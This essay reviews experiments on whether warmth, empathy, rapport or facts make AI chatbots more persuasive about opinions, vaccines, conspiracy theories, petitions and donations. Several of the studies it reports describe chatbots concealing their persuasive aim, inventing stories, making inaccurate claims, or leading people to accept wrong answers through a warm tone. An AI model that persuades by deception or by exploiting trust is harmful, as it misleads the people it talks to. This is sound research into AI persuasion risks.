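The phrases did not make people feel better treated. Participants rated the chatbot on a ten-item scale that included whether they had felt understood and whether it had taken their emotions into account. The average was 2.9 out of 5 with the phrases and 3.0 without them. People were also slightly less willing to use the chatbot again if it had used the phrases (3.2 against 3.5), though this difference could be due to chance.

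The phrases did seem to do harm when the chatbot kept failing to understand. Once more than about 4% of its replies were requests to rephrase the question, people rated it lower on that scale if it had also expressed empathy. An assurance of understanding sounds insincere when the next message is "I don't understand". But only 44 of the 196 participants received such a reply, and the share of these replies was the only one of four measures of conversation quality that showed this pattern. Trzebiński and colleagues found only a marginal, indirect sign that the phrases lowered people's intention to get vaccinated in those failed conversations.

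A larger trial used a modern model but didn't isolate tone. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents whose children were eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer, but hadn't received it as far as the parents knew. One group talked to GPT-4o in its default style, which often included paragraphs and bullet points. A second group talked to a version prompted to be conversational and use at most three sentences per message. A third group read official health materials, and a fourth received no message.

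Immediately afterwards, the default chatbot had raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.48 standard deviations compared with no message, and the conversational chatbot had raised it by 0.33. The chattier style may not explain this gap, because the conversational chatbot wrote an average of 373 words to each parent and the default one wrote 821, so parents who talked to the conversational one probably also received less information. After 15 days, only the conversational chatbot still had a detectable effect, and by day 45 neither did.

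Sehgal and colleagues also analysed what the chatbots said. Parents whose conversations contained more personalised, empathy-focused exchanges ended up with lower intentions to vaccinate, but this doesn't show that the empathy put them off. A parent who describes a frightening experience with a vaccine will draw more sympathy from a chatbot than one who asks where to book, and was probably less likely to vaccinate in the first place. The researchers make a similar point. Random assignment does support comparing the default chatbot with the official materials. Parents rated the chatbot as more empathetic, but the materials had at least as large an effect (0.53), and some of that effect lasted to day 45.

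### Does warmth work on people who are unsure?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), by the team that ran the flood-barrier experiment, reports the clearest finding in favour of warmth. In the study, 199 people answered six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot, which was warm for some participants and neutral for others. The chatbot was right three times and wrong three times, and the researchers randomised which questions it got wrong. People could search the web or ask another AI before answering, and a browser extension recorded whether they did.

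When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. Whether they checked its answers depended mostly on personal traits, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some people checked regardless of the circumstances, and others trusted the chatbot by default.

It makes sense that tone would matter more for wrong answers. People who check a correct answer will usually agree with it, whatever its tone. They have reason to resist a wrong answer, but a pleasant manner could weaken that resistance. The researchers suggest that uncertainty explains the difference.

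The result is worrying because warmth led people to accept false statements. But the researchers had predicted that warmth would increase agreement with the chatbot generally, so the finding is narrower than their hypothesis and needs to be replicated. Participants were also choosing answers in a quiz that paid 10 pence a question, which is closer to relying on the chatbot than to believing it.

Oleksa's thesis contains a similar hint. Among people who were less confident in their first answers, those with the warm chatbot moved 28% of the way to its recommendation, and those with the neutral one moved 11%. Among more confident people, there was almost no difference. But this was one of about sixteen such comparisons, and Oleksa notes that none would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

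Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the flood-barrier experiment were also unfamiliar with the topic, and warmth did not help overall. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants' uncertainty mattered little because a wrong decision had no personal consequences, but a wrong answer in the quiz didn't have serious consequences either. The flood-barrier assistant also contradicted experts whose assessment participants had just read, whereas the quiz chatbot was the only adviser unless people looked for another. Warmth may help a chatbot more when it fills a gap in someone's knowledge than when it contradicts a credible source, though no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

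### Adapting to the listener

Good listeners notice how the other person is reacting, which a fixed set of kind phrases leaves out. *Sensed but Not Told* describes an attempt to give a chatbot this ability. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of them, the model received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state, choose a tone and adapt its reply.

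People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had this information, and in 12 of 46 when it did not. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07. The effect is sizeable but very uncertain, because there were so few participants.

The chatbot was more persuasive when it adapted, but probably not because of empathy. It could change its arguments as well as its tone. It also asked fewer questions, with 68% of its replies containing a question mark when it adapted, compared with 92% when it didn't. Asking to learn more is one of the three components of empathy in the EPITOME coding scheme, so by that measure the chatbot was less empathetic when it adapted.

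### Liking a model and believing it

Warmth has a better record in studies that ask people what they think of a chatbot. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, people had more than 2,000 interactions with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Besides the modest gains in trust, going from minimal to maximal warmth made people feel closer to the chatbot by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The same increase in cognitive or affective empathy added about 0.25 points. Warmth also raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.4 points, which is evidence against the idea that a friendly chatbot seems less capable.

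Instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.3 points, but their ratings of its competence by 0.8. Participants may therefore have trusted the chatbot more because its replies seemed more capable, rather than because they felt understood.

Other research on empathetic chatbots also doesn't measure changes in belief. *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of Government Chatbot Empathy* describes an experiment in which 148 people looked at scripted chats about renewing an identity card and were assessed on whether they would keep using the chatbot. Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026), in *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, do connect feelings to persuasion. People who felt more emotional connection with the World Health Organization's chatbot also saw the organisation as more committed to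 dialogue, and those who saw it that way were more willing to get vaccinated. But the study didn't vary the chatbot's behaviour, and people who already favour vaccines may like the organisation and its chatbot more.

People can like a humanlike AI more and still be less influenced by it. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer to match. In another, a voice agent advised people on moral judgments, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged you. They liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one more. In a third, people played a game in which each side can cooperate or betray the other, and their cooperation fell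 over time with a humanlike agent but not with a robotic one. In a driving simulation, people didn't consistently obey either kind.

Scott-Sharoni's explanation is automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. An AI that seems human loses some of that advantage. This fits Tomaino's finding that people argue less when they believe they are talking to a machine. It could also explain how warmth might make a chatbot more likeable but less influential, since maximal warmth raised human-likeness ratings by 1.3 points in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. However, Georgia Tech gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and the trivia result is a correlation with people's own ratings. An AI can also seem human without expressing any concern, for example because it has a name and a natural voice.

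The gains in trust that Kadambi and colleagues found may also be irrelevant to most real chatbots. Nearly all of the improvement came between minimal and medium warmth, and going from medium to maximal made no detectable difference. Cognitive empathy showed the same pattern. A chatbot instructed to show minimal warmth is colder than anything most people use, whereas participants in the flood-barrier experiment found even the "neutral" assistant fairly warm. Coldness may well reduce trust in a chatbot, but extra warmth adds little when the chatbot is already pleasant.

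## Does building rapport work better than giving facts?

A persuader has to choose how to use a conversation. If a chatbot uses its first two messages to ask the woman about her father and how she is coping, it has less room to explain the exemption for carers, though her answers might help it choose better arguments. Experiments with fixed arguments can't capture this trade-off. Other trials change a chatbot's whole strategy, so the content and tone of its messages change together. They can show which strategy persuades more, but it is harder to tell why.

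### Eight strategies compared

In each conversation in the large British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, one of 19 models argued for one of 707 political positions. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven each added a strategy, usually one from research on political persuasion. The table shows how many points each strategy gained or lost on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with the basic prompt.

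| Strategy | What the prompt emphasised | Difference from basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts, evidence and expert opinion | +2.29 |
| Mixed | Free choice among the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Many arguments, and rebuttals of objections | +1.26 |
| Social norms | Showing that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Personal stories with emotional detail | −0.02 |
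| Moral reframing | Appeals to the user's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening first, arguments later | −1.53 |

The information prompt moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Deep canvassing came last, though it still moved opinions by nearly 7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between deep canvassing and the basic prompt is about 1.1 to 2.0 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

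The deep canvassing prompt asked for much of what psychologists would call expressed empathy. It told the model to ask open-ended questions, repeat back what it heard, and validate the person's emotions "while gently challenging inconsistencies". The model was supposed to offer evidence or anecdotes only after it understood the person's main view. The information prompt told the model to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals". The gap between the two prompts was 3.8 points.

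The models seem to have followed their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for signs of each strategy, the strategy in the model's prompt got the highest average score, but no human graders checked these scores. Participants rated the statement "I felt understood by my conversation partner", but the published comparison of strategies leaves out these ratings, so it is unclear whether deep canvassing made people feel more understood.

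The size of the loss also varied a lot across three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the first study, where each person had two conversations, deep canvassing lost 1.5 points in the first conversation and 0.7 in the second. It lost 0.7 points in the second study and 3.5 in the third. Each 0.7-point loss could be due to chance. The type of model doesn't fully explain the variation. The third study used only commercial models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but so did the second conversation of the first study, where the loss was small.

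### Does listening crowd out facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the successful strategies worked mainly by supplying information. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and called this count the conversation's information density. "Carers who drive a patient to hospital can register for an exemption" would count as a claim, but "I can see why you're worried" would not. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated strongly (0.87) with those of two professional fact-checkers.

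Prompts that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change (interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, a chatbot that makes five fewer claims because it spends its opening messages asking questions would be expected to lose 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 points of persuasion.

It is a coincidence that deep canvassing lost almost exactly that much. The deep canvassing conversations didn't contain five fewer claims, because the basic prompt produced few claims to begin with.

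| Conversations | Claims, basic prompt | Claims, deep canvassing | Loss predicted by slope | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, first conversation | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| First study, second conversation | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Second study | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Third study | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Making fewer claims accounts for about 15% to 40% of the persuasion lost with deep canvassing. Moral reframing produced about as few claims but lost only half as much persuasion, so something else about listening first probably made deep canvassing less effective.

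One possible explanation is that open-ended questions lead people to rehearse their own side, which could entrench their views, as arguing back seems to do in Tomaino's experiments. However, everyone in the British trials had written down their reasons before the conversation, so the questions may not have added much rehearsal. Another is that validation sounds like agreement. If a chatbot tells someone that her objection makes sense, she may reasonably conclude that she doesn't need to give it up. The trials didn't test either explanation.

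### Why the slope doesn't prove that facts persuade

Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, we can be confident that the prompts caused the differences in both opinion and the number of claims. But the claims may not have caused the differences in opinion, since each prompt changed several things at once. The information prompt also included instructions to use analogies, correct misconceptions and break complicated points into smaller ones, and any of these could have made the model more persuasive. A more direct test would use the same strategy throughout but ask for five claims in some conversations and fifteen in others.

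The number of claims can be a poor guide to how persuasive a prompt is. In the third study, the social norms prompt produced 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 for the basic prompt. Based on the slope, it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The claim that most people in your area support a policy can be checked, but it may not give you much reason to support the policy yourself. A claim's contribution to the argument presumably matters more than whether it can be checked.

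Still, the evidence linking information to persuasion goes beyond these eight prompts. Across all conditions in the trials, including different models and kinds of training, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The pattern also held when the researchers measured information by participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of by the number of claims.

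These claims weren't always true. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The falsehoods don't seem to explain why the model was persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. Even so, persuading people with claims presented as facts isn't necessarily rational persuasion as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, because their definition requires trustworthy evidence.

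### Why the result isn't a verdict on empathy

Deep canvassing combines empathy with listening first and arguing later. A chatbot could instead start with its best evidence and express concern along the way, as in the warm reply about the driving charge, but none of the eight prompts asked for this. The trials are therefore good evidence against delaying arguments in order to listen, but much weaker evidence against expressing concern.

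The format may also have put listening at a disadvantage. Conversations could last at most ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A door-to-door canvasser has about as much time, but people speak faster than they type, so the canvasser can hear someone out and still have time to argue. With a chatbot, two or three turns of questions take up much of the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn against concluding that deep canvassing and storytelling are weak in general. These strategies may work less well when an AI uses them, for example because people see AI as less empathetic. A chatbot also has no personal experiences, so when the storytelling prompt required it to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, it had to make that person up. This could be why stories neither helped nor hurt here, although they were the effective part of the canvassing experiment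 by Santoro and colleagues.

One supposed benefit of listening is that it reveals what matters to the other person, and the trials tested this separately. For half the participants in the first study, the researchers gave the model their initial ratings and written reasons for their views. A good listener would find out roughly the same things in the first few minutes, but the model got them without using any turns on questions. This information made almost no difference in the first conversation and added 0.6 points in the second. Across all three studies, which also included more elaborate kinds of personalisation, the average gain was 0.43 points.

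Models without this information could still learn about people during the conversation, so the comparison probably understates the value of knowing someone's reasons. But if that knowledge were very valuable, having it from the start should have helped more.

### Taking apart a polite chatbot

Researchers studying conspiracy theories started with a chatbot that was both polite and full of facts, then removed one feature at a time. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) describes the original experiments, in which 2,190 believers talked to GPT-4 Turbo about a theory they had chosen. Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

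One participant believed aliens had appeared at a Miami mall, because so many police had turned up. The chatbot began, "I appreciate your perspective, and it does sound like quite an event!" It then explained why police might send a large force to a fight between teenagers, and why a video might be misleading. The participant's belief dropped from 78 to 12 on a 100-point scale. We can't tell from this conversation alone how much the appreciation contributed.

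Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out which features of these conversations mattered. In their first study, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 summed up the belief in one statement, which they rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after talking to the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of eight conditions:

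- The baseline condition repeated the original treatment, in which the chatbot answered people's reasons with evidence.
- In "Just-the-Facts", the chatbot had instructions to inform people rather than persuade them, while still giving facts and counterarguments.
- In "No Facts", it had instructions to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, although it still said the theory was false.
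- In "Concise", it kept its replies short, which roughly halved their length.
- In "Overt", participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds.
- In "Adversarial", the researchers presented the conversation as a debate with the AI.
- The last two conditions changed only how or when people rated their belief.

Only the "No Facts" condition substantially reduced the effect. The earlier preprint of *Just the facts* analysed data from 1,297 participants and reported a null effect in this condition. The newer version is more cautious and leaves open the possibility that a chatbot can persuade a little without evidence.

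A chatbot that can't use evidence or reasoning has to rely on things like rapport, stories and appeals to feeling. "No Facts" is therefore the study's closest test of rapport alone, and the result suggests that rapport is a poor substitute for evidence. It doesn't show whether rapport helps when the chatbot can also use evidence.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Nieman Lab in 2024 that the chatbot did "a lot of rapport building". Rand said that in a follow-up study the researchers told it to skip this and present the facts, and that it "still works just as well". Rand guessed that outright rudeness would do harm.

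It isn't clear which condition Rand meant, because the paper doesn't define any of the eight by an absence of rapport. "Just-the-Facts" is the closest match, but the paper describes it as removing the aim of persuading, and a chatbot without that aim can still be friendly. Unless its instructions also ruled out friendliness, the condition shows that a chatbot can persuade without trying to, but it doesn't show whether warmth is needed.

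The study is also too imprecise to show that facts alone work "just as well." The researchers planned their sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. The "Just-the-Facts" condition had 127 participants, compared with 333 in the baseline condition. If rapport had contributed a tenth or a fifth of the effect, the study would probably have missed it.

The chatbot remained about as effective in the "Overt" condition, where people knew it was meant to change their minds. So even if its politeness looked like a sales technique, it can't have aroused enough suspicion to make its arguments ineffective. But the study didn't compare a polite chatbot with a neutral one under this warning, so suspicion might still have cancelled out some of the benefit of politeness.

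### One message instead of a conversation

The second study by Costello and colleagues provides better evidence about rapport because it compared a full conversation with a single message, which can express empathy but can hardly build a sense of connection. Using the newer model GPT-5.2, they gave 364 people a single message tailored to their belief and 336 a full conversation. Another 203 talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The single message reduced belief about as much as the conversation did.

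In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, political conversations were more persuasive than single messages. However, those messages were only about 200 words long, so a conversation left much more room for arguments. People in the conspiracy study had also explained their reasons in detail beforehand, which gave the chatbot something specific to answer in its only message. If conversation helps mostly by giving the chatbot more room for arguments and letting it learn people's reasons, political conversations might be more persuasive than single messages even without rapport.

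Costello and colleagues also had language models rate the conversations for 16 persuasion strategies. Belief fell further in conversations with more factual argument, but rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy did not show the same link. Participants' own explanations were consistent with this. Those explanations are weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, partly because people often don't know what influenced them. The survey also asked those who had changed their minds what they found persuasive about "the AI's comments", which makes people more likely to mention its arguments than its manner.

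Facts may matter less for political questions than for conspiracy theories, which people can test against evidence. For example, people can agree on all the facts about a charge for driving and still disagree about what drivers owe their neighbours.

### When facts made a model less persuasive

Facts don't always help chatbots change political opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour, or about letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Some chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and others had the information prompt from the British trials.

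Averaged across models, the information prompt had no advantage, but the results varied widely between models. In the second experiment, GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side of the issue by 20.4 percentage points with the plain prompt, compared with a placebo group, but by only 11.0 points with the information prompt. The drop appeared on both issues, whichever side GPT-5 argued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did somewhat better with the information prompt, and Gemini 3 did somewhat worse. These figures count people who changed sides, so they aren't comparable with the British figures, which measure average movement along a scale.

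Chen and colleagues had one language model compare batches of conversations and suggest strategies that might explain the differences in persuasion, which produced a list of ten. Another model then rated all 4,790 conversations for each strategy, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The table shows the ratings for GPT-5 and Claude on six of the strategies.

| Strategy | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, information | Claude, plain | Claude, information |
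|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources, evidence and numbers | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Questions about the user | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Calls to action | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Hedging and trade-offs | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Argumentative framing | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Persuasive effect (points) | 20.4 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

The information prompt made both models cite far more evidence, as intended. But GPT-5 also became noticeably less affirming and asked fewer questions, while Claude changed less. The prompt may therefore have reduced GPT-5's rapport along with its persuasiveness. It also made GPT-5 hedge more, and a persuader that keeps mentioning trade-offs weakens its own case. Because so much changed at once, the experiment can't show which changes made GPT-5 less persuasive.

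Chen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from earlier ones partly because they tested other models. They also criticise the method of a 2025 study of three elections, in which Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts by forbidding the AI to use them. Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation generally, so a loss of persuasion wouldn't prove that the facts themselves had been persuasive. The same objection applies to the "No Facts" condition in the conspiracy study, because a chatbot that has to tell someone her theory is false without giving any reason may seem evasive.

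### Rapport goes with persuasion, but does it cause it?

Of the results from the same ratings, the one for "Rapport and Affirmation" most supports the idea that empathy persuades. This category is close to expressed empathy because it requires the chatbot to validate the user's feelings or concerns, or to build emotional rapport. Politeness alone doesn't count. "I understand your point" earns only a 3, while a 5 requires the chatbot to acknowledge specific feelings repeatedly, such as a user's worry about her family's finances.

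Each additional point on this rating was associated with 0.121 points more opinion change on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.082 to 0.159), or about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The estimate was nearly the same among conversations that used the same type of prompt (0.125). It was larger among conversations with the same model (0.167) and among those with both the same model and the same type of prompt (0.164). Citing sources and numbers had no detectable link with opinion change (0.007).

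These comparisons rule out the explanation that the more affirming models or prompts happened to be more persuasive for other reasons, but differences between users could still explain the results. A chatbot responds to what the user says, so an agreeable user and a stubborn one will have different conversations with the same model and prompt.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how this could happen. A participant who was "on the fence" about college fees for immigrants called one of the chatbot's arguments a fair point, and the chatbot replied that it appreciated her "seeing the value" in supporting long-term residents. The rater gave this conversation the top score for rapport. But some of the affirmation came after the participant had started to agree, so it can't have caused that agreement.

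The ratings for other strategies probably have the same problem. Urging people to act, for instance by contacting their representatives, had the strongest link with opinion change of all ten strategies (0.379). In another of the appendix's examples, the chatbot did this just after saying it was glad to be "on the same page" as the user. Argumentative framing (challenging or rebutting the user) had a strong negative link (−0.334). A chatbot has more to rebut when someone keeps disagreeing, so we would expect this link even if rebuttals did no harm.

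Randomised comparisons suggest the opposite about both rebuttal and listening. In the British trials, the debate prompt, which told models to rebut people's counterarguments, made them 1.26 points more persuasive. In the conspiracy study, presenting the conversation as a debate didn't make the chatbot noticeably less persuasive. Deep canvassing, which tells a model to listen and validate, reduced persuasion. These comparisons don't exactly match the ratings, because a model can rebut someone warmly or listen without much affirmation. But random assignment is a better guide to cause and effect than correlation.

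Differences between the models give another reason to doubt that rapport is a major cause of persuasion. Grok 4 with the plain prompt had the highest average rapport rating of the eight combinations of model and prompt (3.5), but it was the least persuasive. Across all eight, the correlation between rapport and persuasive effect is only about 0.15. Eight combinations are too few to settle the question, though, and the models differ in many other ways.

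Even if we took the coefficient as causal, lower rapport would explain only part of GPT-5's loss on the five-point scale. The information prompt lowered GPT-5's rapport rating by 0.56 points. At 0.121 per point, that predicts a loss of about 0.07, but the actual loss was 0.24.

The HPV vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues found the opposite correlation, probably because the chatbot expressed more sympathy to worried parents. In the political conversations, the chatbot may likewise have given more affirmation to people who were starting to agree with it.

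## Does empathy move people to act?

Empathy could get people to act without changing their opinions. For example, getting someone to sign a petition often doesn't require changing her mind, because she may already agree with it but be busy, or doubt that one more name will make a difference. New facts about the issue might not get her to sign, even if they would win over an opponent. Kindness might work better, because people agree more readily to requests from someone they like, as Robert Cialdini observed.

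Expressed empathy could also make people less likely to act. If a chatbot tells a tired supporter that she already does a great deal for other people, she has a good excuse to put off the petition.

### Real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments on political action with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned each person one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the welfare of pigs. A chatbot, instructed not to reveal its aim, then tried to persuade the person to sign a real petition. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. To count as having signed, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button.

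In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group. They also gave the organisation about 8p more of a bonus that ranged from 50p to £4. When they could move the money they had raised to a different charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave it where it was. They put slightly more effort into a dull clicking task that earned money for the organisation, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

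In the second experiment, the chatbot raised signing by 19.7 points. These are large effects for seven minutes of conversation. But the control group talked about unrelated topics such as recycling, so a plain explanation of the cause and a direct request might have produced some of these effects.

The second experiment also compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each.

| Strategy | What the prompt emphasised | Rise in signing (points) |
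|---|---|---|
| Combined | Free choice among the other strategies | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | A concrete plan for when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Small verbal commitments that lead to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Empathy and outrage about the cause | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Seeing oneself as someone who acts on her values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
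| Anticipated regret | How it would feel to have done nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact information | Evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The paper's text gives no separate figures for the four strategies with ranges, but they ranked below the top three and above issue information. The overall average implies that these four raised signing by a mean of about 19 points. So emotional activation worked, probably about as well as most of the other strategies.

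Chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as those between the eight strategies (p = .002), but a comparison between any two of them has a margin of error of about 4 points. The combined strategy was very likely better than issue information, though it is much less certain that emotional activation was better too.

### Do facts get people to sign?

Issue information, which had changed opinions most in the earlier British trials, was again among the best strategies for changing opinions here, but it ranked last for signatures. Similarly, in the first experiment, issue information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but their effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points, respectively).

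Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also asked people how much they had learned. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, those in which people said they learned more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but did not win more signatures (−0.15). The correlations were nearly identical in the second experiment.

The paper's broader claim, that effects on attitudes and on actions are uncorrelated, is less well supported. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link is still possible. The evidence about learning is firmer, because the confidence interval for the correlation between learning and attitudes in the first experiment doesn't overlap with the one for learning and signing.

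One likely reason for the split is that attitudes and signing changed in different people. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbots mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the petition, but mostly raised signing among those who did. Campaigners have long treated these as separate tasks and call the second mobilisation. Supporters who haven't signed may not need more statistics about the issue.

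Someone who already agrees with a petition has little resistance for empathy to reduce, so empathy would have to get her to sign in some other way, such as by making her reluctant to disappoint a friendly chatbot.

The advice to give people facts therefore applies only partly to action. The issue information prompt still raised signing by 16 points compared with the control group, but facts lacked the advantage over other approaches that they have when the aim is to change someone's opinion.

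### Feeling for the cause or for the listener

The emotional activation prompt told the chatbot to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid imagery, perspective-taking and a focus on injustice. In this prompt, "empathy" means what the participant feels for those affected, not the empathy the chatbot expresses towards the participant.

An emotional appeal for the petition about pigs might be "Imagine spending weeks in a crate too narrow to turn around in." It gives someone a reason to sign by making the animals' suffering vivid. If she says she can't face more bad news, an empathetic reply might be "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you'd want a break from it." She may feel better understood, but the reply gives her no reason to sign.

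Emotional appeals often work by making people angry or upset, while sympathy is usually meant to comfort them, so the two can work against each other. A chatbot can use both in the same conversation, but the success of emotional appeals is not evidence that expressed empathy gets people to act.

### Eight personalities ask for a donation

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested how emotional language affects donations. In the study, 360 people from the United Kingdom and the European Union who had given to charity before talked for three minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot called itself Alex and was raising money for an invented wildlife charity.

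Alex had one of eight personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The rational versions used statistics and research, while the emotional ones told personal stories full of grief or joy. Afterwards, participants received an imaginary €10 and said how much of it they would give to the charity.

The amounts people gave did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = .07) or between the emotional and rational versions. People gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = .05).

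Personality had clearer effects on people's mood and their opinion of the chatbot. The pessimistic versions put people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and less competent. The rational versions seemed more competent than the emotional ones. Donations were slightly higher with the pessimistic versions, though they should have been lower if trust and perceived competence drove donations. The worse mood may have made people want to help, or the small difference may be due to chance.

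The emotional versions didn't detectably make people feel more for the animals than the rational ones did. This may be partly because the two weren't distinct enough. When Genç and colleagues asked a separate group to identify the chatbot's personality, 74% correctly said whether it was emotional or rational. For the versions that were both pessimistic and rational, fewer than half did, perhaps because people find gloomy statistics emotional too.

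People who reported more empathy for the cause gave more, by €1.89 for each point on the rating scale. Those who reported feeling closer to the chatbot also gave more, by €1.00 per point. But participants made these ratings after deciding how much to donate. Someone who has just offered most of her €10 to displaced animals has a reason to say she cares about them, so the donation may have influenced the rating.

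About 180 people heard each kind of appeal, so the study was likely to detect a difference between the emotional and rational versions only if it was at least 0.3 standard deviations. The study also can't show whether taking an interest in the listener helps, because all eight versions tried to establish a connection by asking about a charity the person had supported before.

### Chatbots against professional fundraisers

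If raising money depended on rapport, we might expect experienced human fundraisers to beat a machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in the last of four experiments comparing AI with skilled persuaders, which together covered 18,978 conversations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour to raise money for the same charity by text chat. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which they instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, this time with real money.

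A conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with a chat about something else, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3p. An earlier version of the paper reported increases of 6.4p and 17.2p, so the AI's effect was roughly three times the canvassers' in both versions. Its advantage was smaller in an experiment on political opinions, where the AI shifted people by about 13 points and canvassers from the same kind of background shifted them by about 7.

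Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they rated it higher on almost everything else too. The researchers asked about seven possible reasons for giving, such as emotion, regret and having a concrete plan, and the AI scored higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. Such uniformly higher ratings may reflect a generally good impression of the conversation, so we can't tell from them whether empathy or some other quality led people to give.

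Another possible explanation, from the experiments on opinions, is that the AI says more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI was held to human-like limits on length and speed, it lost its lead over coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, but it also lowered their sense of being understood by about 7 points. A short reply has less room to respond to what someone has said. The researchers conclude that the restriction mainly affected information, and the larger drops in the first two ratings support that, but some of the lost persuasion could have come from weaker rapport.

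It is also unclear whether information and speed explain the donations, because the fundraising experiment did not include a slower AI. In the petition experiment, facts about the issue were the least effective way to win signatures. Facts about what a donation achieves may work better, but Claude had the same instructions with everyone, so we can't tell from the fundraising experiment whether these facts mattered more than a friendly manner or a direct request.

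The text format also removed much of what fundraisers normally use to build rapport, such as smiles and tone of voice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that humans may do better in person. They add that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that a request from a friend can be unusually effective.

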